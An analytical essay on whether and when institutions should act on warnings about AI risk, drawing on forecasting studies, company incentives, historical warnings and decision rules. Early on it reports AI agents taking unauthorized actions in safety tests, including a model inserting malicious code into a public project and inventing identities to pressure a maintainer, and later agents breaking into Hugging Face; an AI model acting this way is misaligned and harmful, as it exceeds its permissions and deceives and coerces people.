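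The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, though theoretical arguments generally didn't. Some such demonstrations have since appeared. Brunnermeier describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so a skeptic could reasonably discount the result. New forecasts from the same 22 people would be useful.

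One commenter on the follow-up thought the skeptics' continued disagreement was strong evidence against the warners' argument. The commenter reasoned that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade intelligent people chosen for their good record. Another commenter had pointed out that predicting something unprecedented takes a longer argument than saying it has never happened. That explains why the warners' argument is long, but doesn't make it more reliable. How much the skeptics' judgment should count depends on whether their record at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI.

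### Whose forecasts came true?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table shows the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
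| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true figure is much lower. The results still favor the experts, as does Todd's scoring of more recent forecasts.

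The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure. The true amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' assumption that the world changes slowly made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

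Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Outsiders can't use forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions to decide whose view of the long-term danger to adopt, because participants who did well on those questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are a good reason to distrust their timing, but they don't show that the experts' estimate of 3% is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

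More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. People who must make decisions about AI before then won't have those results.

### How the expert panel's forecasts have changed

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, which began with 339 experts. The median expert then gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, he had found with the company's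 model Claude.

The panel's superforecasters have moved closer to its experts on how important AI will be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Assuming a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that human-level AI exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nine months of AI news apparently narrowed the gap between the two groups more than the months of paid debate did in 2022, though the people and the questions were different.

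Superforecasters are slightly more worried than experts about AI disasters short of a global catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything that large could happen.

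An institution that treats AI as roughly as safe as other software can no longer cite the superforecasters for support. It can still cite them as evidence against a high chance of extinction, but their 2022 forecasts are now old and came from people who expected much slower AI progress.

Forecasting software may be more neutral than human experts, but its forecasts about 2100 are just as hard to check. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that leading human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

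### Which listeners change their minds?

Newcomers are much easier to persuade than experts, judging by a small experiment at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

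| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to people's estimates beforehand, but afterwards those less familiar with it tended to give higher estimates. The least familiar also gained the most confidence in their answers.

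Experts may have kept their views because they had already heard the arguments and allowed for them, which would be reasonable, or because they noticed weaknesses that newcomers missed. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, but only two of the ten changed their answers, so there is little to explain. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the speaker helped write the study. People answered right after hearing him, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

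A talk by a persuasive skeptic might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether they were moved by a sound argument or a persuasive speaker. Officials who are new to the subject also have trouble telling the two apart, and may believe whichever expert they met last.

### Discounting for interest

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that sell it and that gain from seeming powerful. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes this charge against Anthropic in particular. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about the dangers of AI. Seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Telling people that a technology is the most consequential in history warns them,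 but it also attracts investors. Amodei's remedies, which included transparency laws, safety research and progressive taxation, also seemed too modest for someone who thought AI might destabilize civilization within a year or two.

The New Republic doesn't think this is simple hypocrisy, because competition keeps any one company from stopping.

The timing of Anthropic's warnings is weak evidence. The company raised money early in the year, was seeking tens of billions more by the summer, and sold shares to the public in November, so almost any warning it published would have come shortly before or after a fundraising effort. The New Republic's point about modest remedies has weakened because the largest laboratories have since endorsed a slower pace, though endorsing one requires little of them until somebody enforces it.

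The sales-pitch theory may explain why a company publicizes the dangers of AI, but it can't explain why people with nothing to sell also believe in them. The superforecasters who gave a 70% chance of a major accident don't make money when AI seems dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts published by a research group at MIT, covered 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts thought 18 of these risks had a more than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic if business went on as usual.

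A company that wants to sell AI to hospitals and banks also has a reason to call it safe. People outside the companies who warn about AI have something to gain besides money. One commenter on the institute's follow-up said that if the people working on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by admitting a mistake.

How large should the discount be? Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. The company would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement is good publicity. Hearing the announcement should raise the official's estimate only to

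(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

An independent researcher with less access might discover a real danger only 60% of the time, but raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when there is no danger. A warning from that researcher should raise the estimate from 10% to 40%, while the same warning from the company raises it only to 14%, even though the company knows more. A company's interest can make its warning worthless as evidence, but the warning should lower the estimate only if the company would be more likely to give it when the danger isn't real.

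Self-interest also affects some claims more than others. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about how fast AI would progress, so an official who dismissed their predictions as advertising would have been badly wrong. That is a reason to take their claims about AI's power fairly seriously, but their claims about its danger need separate evidence.

### What would make a company's warning credible?

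A warning is more convincing if giving it would leave a company that didn't believe it worse off. Suppose that withholding a model costs a company $1 billion in sales and brings $300 million in publicity. If the model is harmless, the company loses $700 million by withholding it. But if releasing the model would lead to an expected $2 billion in lawsuits and other losses, the company comes out $1.3 billion ahead by withholding it. An outsider who sees the company withhold the model can then infer that it probably believes the danger is real.

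Some members of the expert panel interpreted Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. The inference depends on how much Anthropic gave up by holding the model back. A company that is short of computing power might not have been able to serve many customers anyway, and it gives up much less by delaying a release for a few months than by cancelling it. By 12 June 2026, Anthropic had released Mythos 5, and the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Even a large sacrifice shows only that the company believes in the danger, and the company may be mistaken.

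Admissions of failure are also fairly credible. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it revealed how capable they were, which might impress investors, but it also admitted that it had failed to contain them, which invites lawsuits and regulation. A company that only wanted to advertise its models' abilities could have chosen a less embarrassing example.

Outsiders can trust a test result more if the company couldn't choose which results to publish. Suppose it runs 20 independent safety tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarming result is 64%, so a company looking for publicity will usually find something to announce, and a company that wants to seem safe can publish only the tests that raised no alarm. If an outside group runs the tests and the company agrees beforehand to let it publish every result,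 the company can do neither. The skeptics in the 2023 project had already said they would take such a group's findings seriously.

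## Which warnings have institutions acted on, and when are they right not to?

Institutions act quickly on some warnings and ignore others for years. If the comparison with arbitrage is right, an institution's response should depend largely on how easily it can check the claim, how soon events would show whether the claim is true, who makes it, and how much the institution would have to give up to act. Two famous warnings from finance and a recent one about cryptography are a first test of this.

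### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff appeared to run one of the world's largest hedge funds, but it was a fraud that paid old clients with new clients' money. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about him in 2000, after his employer asked him to match Madoff's steady returns. Markopolos concluded that nobody could, partly because Madoff's supposed strategy needed more stock-index options than existed. The Washington Times (2009) reports that Markopolos told Congress he had needed four hours to see through Madoff's figures. By the time Madoff confessed in December 2008, his clients had lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in.

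The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, then investigated the SEC itself. According to his report, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009), the agency had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation. It had received six substantive complaints since 1992. Its staff opened inquiries but never checked Madoff's trades with an outside party, such as the clearing house that records who owns American shares. Kotz found no evidence that the staff had improper ties to Madoff. Senator Charles Grassley blamed "a culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite".

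This case fits the theory badly. The SEC could have found out whether the claim was true at any time with a few inquiries. Markopolos didn't depend on a sponsor's patience, and he kept going for eight years. More likely, the staff lacked the skill or the will to check. They also doubted him because he was neither a client nor an employee of Madoff's, although a proper check would have made his motives irrelevant.

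The theory does help explain why other investors didn't stop the fraud. Nobody could sell Madoff's fund short, so anyone who recognized the fraud could only keep their own money out, and his clients learned nothing from that.

### Raghuram Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, at the central bankers' annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that bankers and fund managers shared in the gains they made but bore little of the losses, and that clients judged them against each other. They therefore had good reason to take risks that seldom cause losses, such as selling insurance against rare disasters, and to take the same risks as everyone else. If many of them lost money at once, he warned, banks might stop lending to each other. Lawrence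 Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided.

Lending between banks seized up in August 2007, and a year later the financial system nearly collapsed. Rajan, now famous for having foreseen the crisis, had warned only of a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown" and had given no date.

No test available in 2005 could have settled Rajan's claim, and acting on it would have meant changing how a whole industry pays people. Both facts fit the theory. But he had an excellent reputation, a senior job and the attention of the world's central bankers, so lack of support can't explain why they did so little. Many in the audience disagreed with his argument, and even someone who accepted all of it would have thought a meltdown unlikely. After the crisis, the European Union made banks defer a large part of their senior staff's bonuses, in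 line with his argument.

### The cryptography warning of 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and withheld their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

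Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Outsiders don't know exactly how long the governments took to respond, because the companies also withheld the dates of discovery. But the companies said the discoveries came "in recent months", so the governments took far less time than the eight years Markopolos spent writing to the SEC.

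Specialists can often check a claim like this without trusting whoever makes it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog's commentary on earlier findings, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to verify because, although a computer can check the proof, a human expert still has to check that the theorem states the right thing.

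Acting was also fairly easy, because governments had already planned the move to post-quantum standards and only had to speed it up. The companies had a reason to seem powerful, but they also took on extra work by bringing their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The two agencies believed the same warning but responded differently. Britain kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, said this encryption already protected about 70% of the country's internet traffic and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He also used the discovery to insist that the existing deadlines weren't optional.

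The public, who could not check any of the claims, had a much more confusing week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Anthropic first published an unrelated theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. Two days later the NSA made its urgent appeal, but a separate official statement the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged, and a US official had to tell people they didn't need to hoard food.

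The table compares these three warnings with the warning of an AI takeover.

| Warning | Could the institution check it? | Who gave it | Cost of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff's fund is a fraud | Yes, at any time | An analyst at another firm | A few inquiries | Inquiries that missed the fraud |
| Bankers' pay could cause a crisis | Only in part, and it had no date | The IMF's chief economist | New pay rules for a whole industry | Little until after the crisis |
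| Some cryptography is weak | Yes, in secret | Two AI companies | Speeding up a planned change | The NSA urged speed, Britain kept its dates |
| AI may take control from people | Not yet, and perhaps never in time | Researchers, some of them at AI companies | Slowing a whole industry | Laboratories endorsed a slower pace |

The takeover warning is much more like Rajan's than like the cryptography warning. A broader warning about AI and hacking falls in between. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies wrote that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital can't test this forecast the way an agency can test a flaw in an algorithm, and it has to pay for its own defenses.

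### What changed observers' minds

Results that outsiders can check have also changed the forecasts of people who follow AI for a living. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

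In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) still doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks the people who expect it are right about the direction. He cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. This means it grows about threefold in a year at the first rate and between eightfold and sixteenfold at the second.

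Patel and Sentinel changed their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but we can't infer from that how dangerous they think it will be. It was also easy for them to change their minds, since neither has to rewrite a budget or pass a law when a forecast changes.

### The false alarms that people forget

Lists of ignored warnings are seriously flawed because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the false alarms. Markopolos wrote a book about his campaign, but people rarely write books about officials who were right to ignore an alarming memo. Some false alarms are remembered because a government acted on them, as when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

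To judge an institution fairly, one has to count all the warnings it receives. Suppose that an agency receives 1,000, each saying that a disaster will happen unless the agency acts, and that 20 of them are correct. Its staff screen the warnings. They pass 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the rest:

correct warnings that pass: 20 × 0.8 = 16

other warnings that pass: 980 × 0.1 = 98

chance that a warning that passes is correct: 16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

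If the staff believed every warning that passed, they would be wrong about six times in seven. They reject 886 warnings, of which 4 are correct, so more than 99% of their rejections are right. A historian could still find four disasters that the agency was warned about, and might conclude that it never listened to warnings.

The 14% depends on invented numbers. The table shows how it changes when one of them does.

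| Change to the example | Chance that a warning that passes is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The staff pass every correct warning | 17% |
| 100 of the 1,000 warnings are correct | 47% |
| A second, independent check is as good as the first | 57% |
| The staff pass only 1% of the other warnings | 62% |

The agency gains far more from getting better at recognizing false alarms than from taking every warning more seriously. A second check helps only if it is independent of the first. The SEC looked into Madoff more than once, but in the later inquiries it again made the mistake of relying on what he told it.

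Most serious warnings about AI give a probability of disaster instead of saying that it is certain. If a warning of a 10% chance of disaster has a 14% chance of being correct, and there is no danger when it is wrong, then the overall chance of disaster is 1.4%. An official who hears "10%" and acts as if it were 1.4% may be reasoning well.

### The skeptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case against treating AI takeover as an urgent risk. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations, which is slow. Factories took almost forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked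 accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. On this view, institutions will have decades to notice problems and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the usual story of how an AI would take over. In one thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that a system which took orders so literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with anything important. A robot sent to buy paperclips quickly would break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down. They regard deception, in which an AI might hide its aims until it was powerful, as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a system's internals, using other AI systems to watch it, and protecting whatever it might attack.

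They call such a takeover a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements settled the question. The sensible response to such a risk is to fund more measurements.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a separate objection to using probabilities of extinction in policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or to a reliable theory, as astronomers do. Neither exists for extinction by AI, so the numbers are guesses. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, they varied enormously even among people who had argued for months.

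They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make the guesses reliable. In a hypothetical case, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but few events are that unlikely, so the error hardly affects the score. The first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Only 38 of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025.

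This result depends on a broad mix of events, most of them not rare. A test made up only of unlikely events would expose the second forecaster much sooner. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is less than a 5% chance that none will happen. Forecasters who exaggerate the chances of rare events are therefore easier to catch than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But passing such a test wouldn't prove that someone can forecast the end of humanity, and their objection about the lack of similar events still applies.

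They also argue on political grounds that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject, and that a guess doesn't meet that standard. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want restrictions. Limits on who may build advanced AI could also increase the danger by concentrating the technology in a few companies whose mistakes would affect everyone.

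One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would make it worse. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates by arguing that they let people keep track of who was right.

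A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. If it rejects a precaution that would be worth taking at a 1% risk, it has acted as though the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that it may still refuse, because a restriction needs stronger grounds than a 50% chance that it does more good than harm. The dispute is therefore partly about how much proof a government should require before it limits what people may do. A high standard protects people from panics, but it takes time to meet. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and the UN's climate panel did not publish its first report until 1990.

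### How 2026 bears on the skeptics' case

The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing fast. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. They also doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. That prediction has narrowly held so far, since the best AI forecasters roughly tied with a team of professionals in the summer of 2026.

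Two other events count against the guide's argument that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. At least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research model, and so were the models that found the weaknesses in cryptography. Slow adoption gives institutions no extra time to deal with a system that affects the outside world before anyone adopts it.

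The cryptography case also supports the skeptics' main recommendation, resilience. They want governments to strengthen whatever an attacker might target instead of relying on control of the AI. Post-quantum encryption is one such defense. Governments and companies had begun to install it for a different reason, and it also protected against the new weaknesses.

The skeptics have also become more specific about what would change their minds. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that their view of AI is correct "unless and until" the trend breaks. He says one way this could happen is recursive self-improvement, which people should take seriously.

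In a note on Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is very different from automating the whole research process. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their users are much better off. But he accepts that people could lose control if AI research ran without them, and thinks this would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes AI as potentially transformative and calls for serious reform of institutions.

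Newport (2026) goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, that nobody knows whether it is possible, and that futurists have been selling the idea of self-improving AI since the 1960s. That idea's age is a poor argument against it, and METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress makes it harder to dismiss. Williams' doubts are easier to defend. He starts from the principle that extraordinary events are rare and need strong evidence, but he admits that no skeptical argument he knows of is decisive, and that this should weigh heavily in what societies decide.

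### Can the theory excuse any failure to persuade?

Anyone whose warning is rejected, including a crank, can always blame impatient sponsors, timid experts and ignorant officials. Someone who uses the limits to arbitrage to explain every failure to persuade is only making excuses.

In the screening example, the staff reject 20% of correct warnings and 90% of the others, so a rejection lowers the chance that a warning is correct from 2% to about 0.5%. If the staff were so short of time, or so afraid of standing out, that they rejected 90% of both kinds, a rejected warning would still have a 2% chance of being correct. The theory can therefore show that a rejection means little, but not that it supports the warning. A rejection would support the warning only if the institution rejected correct warnings more often than false ones, perhaps because it had something to hide.

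Several findings would count against the theory. A researcher could collect every warning an agency received over ten years, have specialists judge how well the evidence supported each one at the time, and see which ones the agency acted on. If the agency ignored well-supported warnings as often when they were easy to check and quick to resolve as when they were not, the obstacles that matter in finance would explain little here. The theory would also be weaker if secure funding did not make warners more influential, or if well-informed people with nothing at stake mostly rejected their warnings.

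By this standard, the record so far is mixed. The cryptography case fits the theory, Rajan's fits in part, and Madoff's counts against it. The forecasting tournament and its follow-up are also hard to reconcile with it, since skeptics who were given time and paid to consider the arguments still weren't persuaded, although they had reputations as forecasters to protect.

### When is a doubtful warning worth acting on?

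An official can act on a warning without believing it. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the chance of the danger times the loss it would prevent. If that chance is 14%, the precaution can cost up to about a seventh of the loss.

Suppose each disaster in the screening example would cost $100 million and each precaution costs $10 million. If the agency acts on all 114 warnings that pass, it spends $1.14 billion and prevents losses of $1.6 billion. This is a good bargain even though 98 of the precautions achieve nothing.

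If each precaution costs $20 million, the agency spends $2.28 billion to prevent the same losses, and would do better to ignore every warning than to act on them all. But if it pays $1 million per warning for a second, independent check, only about 23 warnings pass. Checks and precautions together then cost about $570 million and prevent $1.28 billion of losses, although the agency misses about three more disasters. When a precaution is too expensive to take on a doubtful warning, a cheap check may still be worth paying for. If a proper check on Madoff would have cost $100,000 and saved his clients $1 billion had he been a fraud, it was worth making even at a one-in-five-thousand chance of fraud.

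The same rule may explain why the NSA and its British counterpart responded differently to the cryptography warning. The NSA was advising operators of the country's most sensitive networks, where a breach could be extremely damaging. The British timetable covers organizations in general, many of which have less to lose from a breach and would find it expensive to hurry.

For AI, the rule favors many precautions that skeptics already support. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which would be useful even if nobody lost control of an AI. The rule doesn't clearly favor halting development, because a halt would cost a great deal and the two sides disagree about p by a factor of ten or more.

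### Where the rule breaks down

The rule gives absurd results when the loss is enormous and the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the rule would justify spending $80 billion to prevent it. If a thousand people each warned of a different catastrophe with the same odds and death toll, the rule would justify spending $80 trillion, well over half of the world's annual output. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The comparison is a good reason to ignore tiny probabilities that nobody can support. It is less persuasive against the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, since people routinely insure against smaller risks.

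A single value of p can also hide how much anyone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one. They represent the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and how much is unknown. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has solid evidence and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing. Both can report a probability of 25%, because in each case the evidence against is three times as strong as the evidence for. The rule treats them alike, but after hearing the second expert, a government should put much more of its money into finding out how likely a catastrophe is.

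The rule also assumes that a precaution can only help. A limit on AI development might prevent a takeover, or it might delay medical discoveries and leave the technology with a few careless companies. L then has to include the harm that the precaution could cause, which may be as hard to estimate as the danger itself. Acting on false alarms also makes people take the next warning less seriously. Even a successful precaution can have this effect, since the disaster it prevented never happens.

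Officials can often wait for better evidence, too, which makes sense if it will arrive while the precaution can still work. With encryption, the evidence may not arrive in time, because an attacker can record messages now and decode them years later. Whitehouse made a related point when he rejected the excuse that quantum computers able to break today's encryption "may never turn up". Replacing the encryption takes years, so an organization that waits until it is certain will act too late.

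Finally, the rule adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Moving to new encryption costs money but doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, so a government can justify it to people who doubt the threat. A ban on building certain AI systems would fall on people who may reject the whole argument for it, and they could reasonably ask for better evidence than a calculation that slightly favors the ban.

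## What would let people with correct warnings hold out longer?

The arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model get into trouble because clients can withdraw money just when prices are furthest from the assets' true value. Some real hedge funds guard against this by agreeing limits on withdrawals before they accept a client's money. A lock-up stops new clients from taking money out for a fixed period, typically a year. Many funds also let clients leave only on certain dates, such as the end of a quarter, and only after giving notice.

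Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, tested whether such terms help, using yearly figures for hedge funds from 1994 to 2007. They counted a year as bad if a fund earned less than short-term US government debt, which happened about one year in five. A bad year led investors to withdraw about 13% of assets from funds without a lock-up, but only about 7% from funds with one.

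In the year after a bad one, funds whose clients could leave within three months earned 3.9 percentage points less than they otherwise would have, while funds whose clients had to wait longer earned 1.4 points more. The length of the wait made no difference after very good years, which makes sense if longer waits help funds by keeping clients who want to leave.

Funds choose their own withdrawal terms, so these results don't show that adopting a lock-up would improve any given fund. In Hombert and Thesmar's model, the funds that restrict withdrawals most bet on the largest mispricings, which also rebound the most. When they compared funds with similar strategies, the advantage of a lock-up shrank and could have been due to chance, though the advantage of longer withdrawal terms remained. By some measures, funds with tighter terms also had more volatile returns.

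The protection is also brief. Clients could withdraw the average dollar within about three months, or eight and a half months in funds with a lock-up, whereas someone who warns about AI may need protection for several years.

### The price of a lock-up

Clients dislike lock-ups because they may get stuck with a bad manager. *Hedge funds, signaling, and optimal lockups* (Linnainmaa and Moreira, 2018) models a skilled manager who can make a bet that loses a little in most years and eventually pays well, much like Michael Burry's mortgage insurance. Clients see only the returns, so they may mistake the skilled manager for an unskilled one. Skilled managers therefore avoid the bet. Clients know this, so they treat short-term results as an even better guide to skill, which gives managers still more reason to avoid the bet.

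A lock-up weakens this cycle, but its terms favor the manager. If the manager proves skilled, new clients arrive and the early client's share of the fund shrinks, but if not, the early client can't leave. Clients want compensation for that risk, so managers offer shorter lock-ups than they would need to ignore short-term results. When Linnainmaa and Moreira fitted the model to real hedge funds, the average new manager still gave up 1.46 percentage points of expected return a year to look good in the short run, compared with 0.80 points among managers who survived the first year.

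They point out that the same problem arises wherever a sponsor is unsure of someone's ability and that person can look better now by making later results worse. A research group on a one-year grant is in that position. This also implies that newcomers most need a sponsor's patience, although sponsors have the least reason to trust them.

### Endowments and multi-year grants

A grant for several years, like a lock-up, protects good work from early withdrawals but also keeps money in bad work. Suppose a foundation supports ten research groups at $1 million a year each, and that six do good work and four don't. It reviews their visible results every year, and each review ends the funding of a good group 20% of the time and of a bad group 50% of the time. Over five years, the foundation pays for about 20 years of work by good groups and 8 by bad ones. Only 41% of the good groups keep their funding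 for all five years.

If the sponsor promises every group five years at the start, it pays for 30 years of good work and 20 of bad. The promise adds about 10 years of good work for $22 million, or about $2.2 million per added year. If only two of the ten groups were good, each added year of good work would cost about $8.5 million. A long commitment is therefore worth much more to a sponsor who can pick good groups at the start, but it doesn't help the sponsor pick them.

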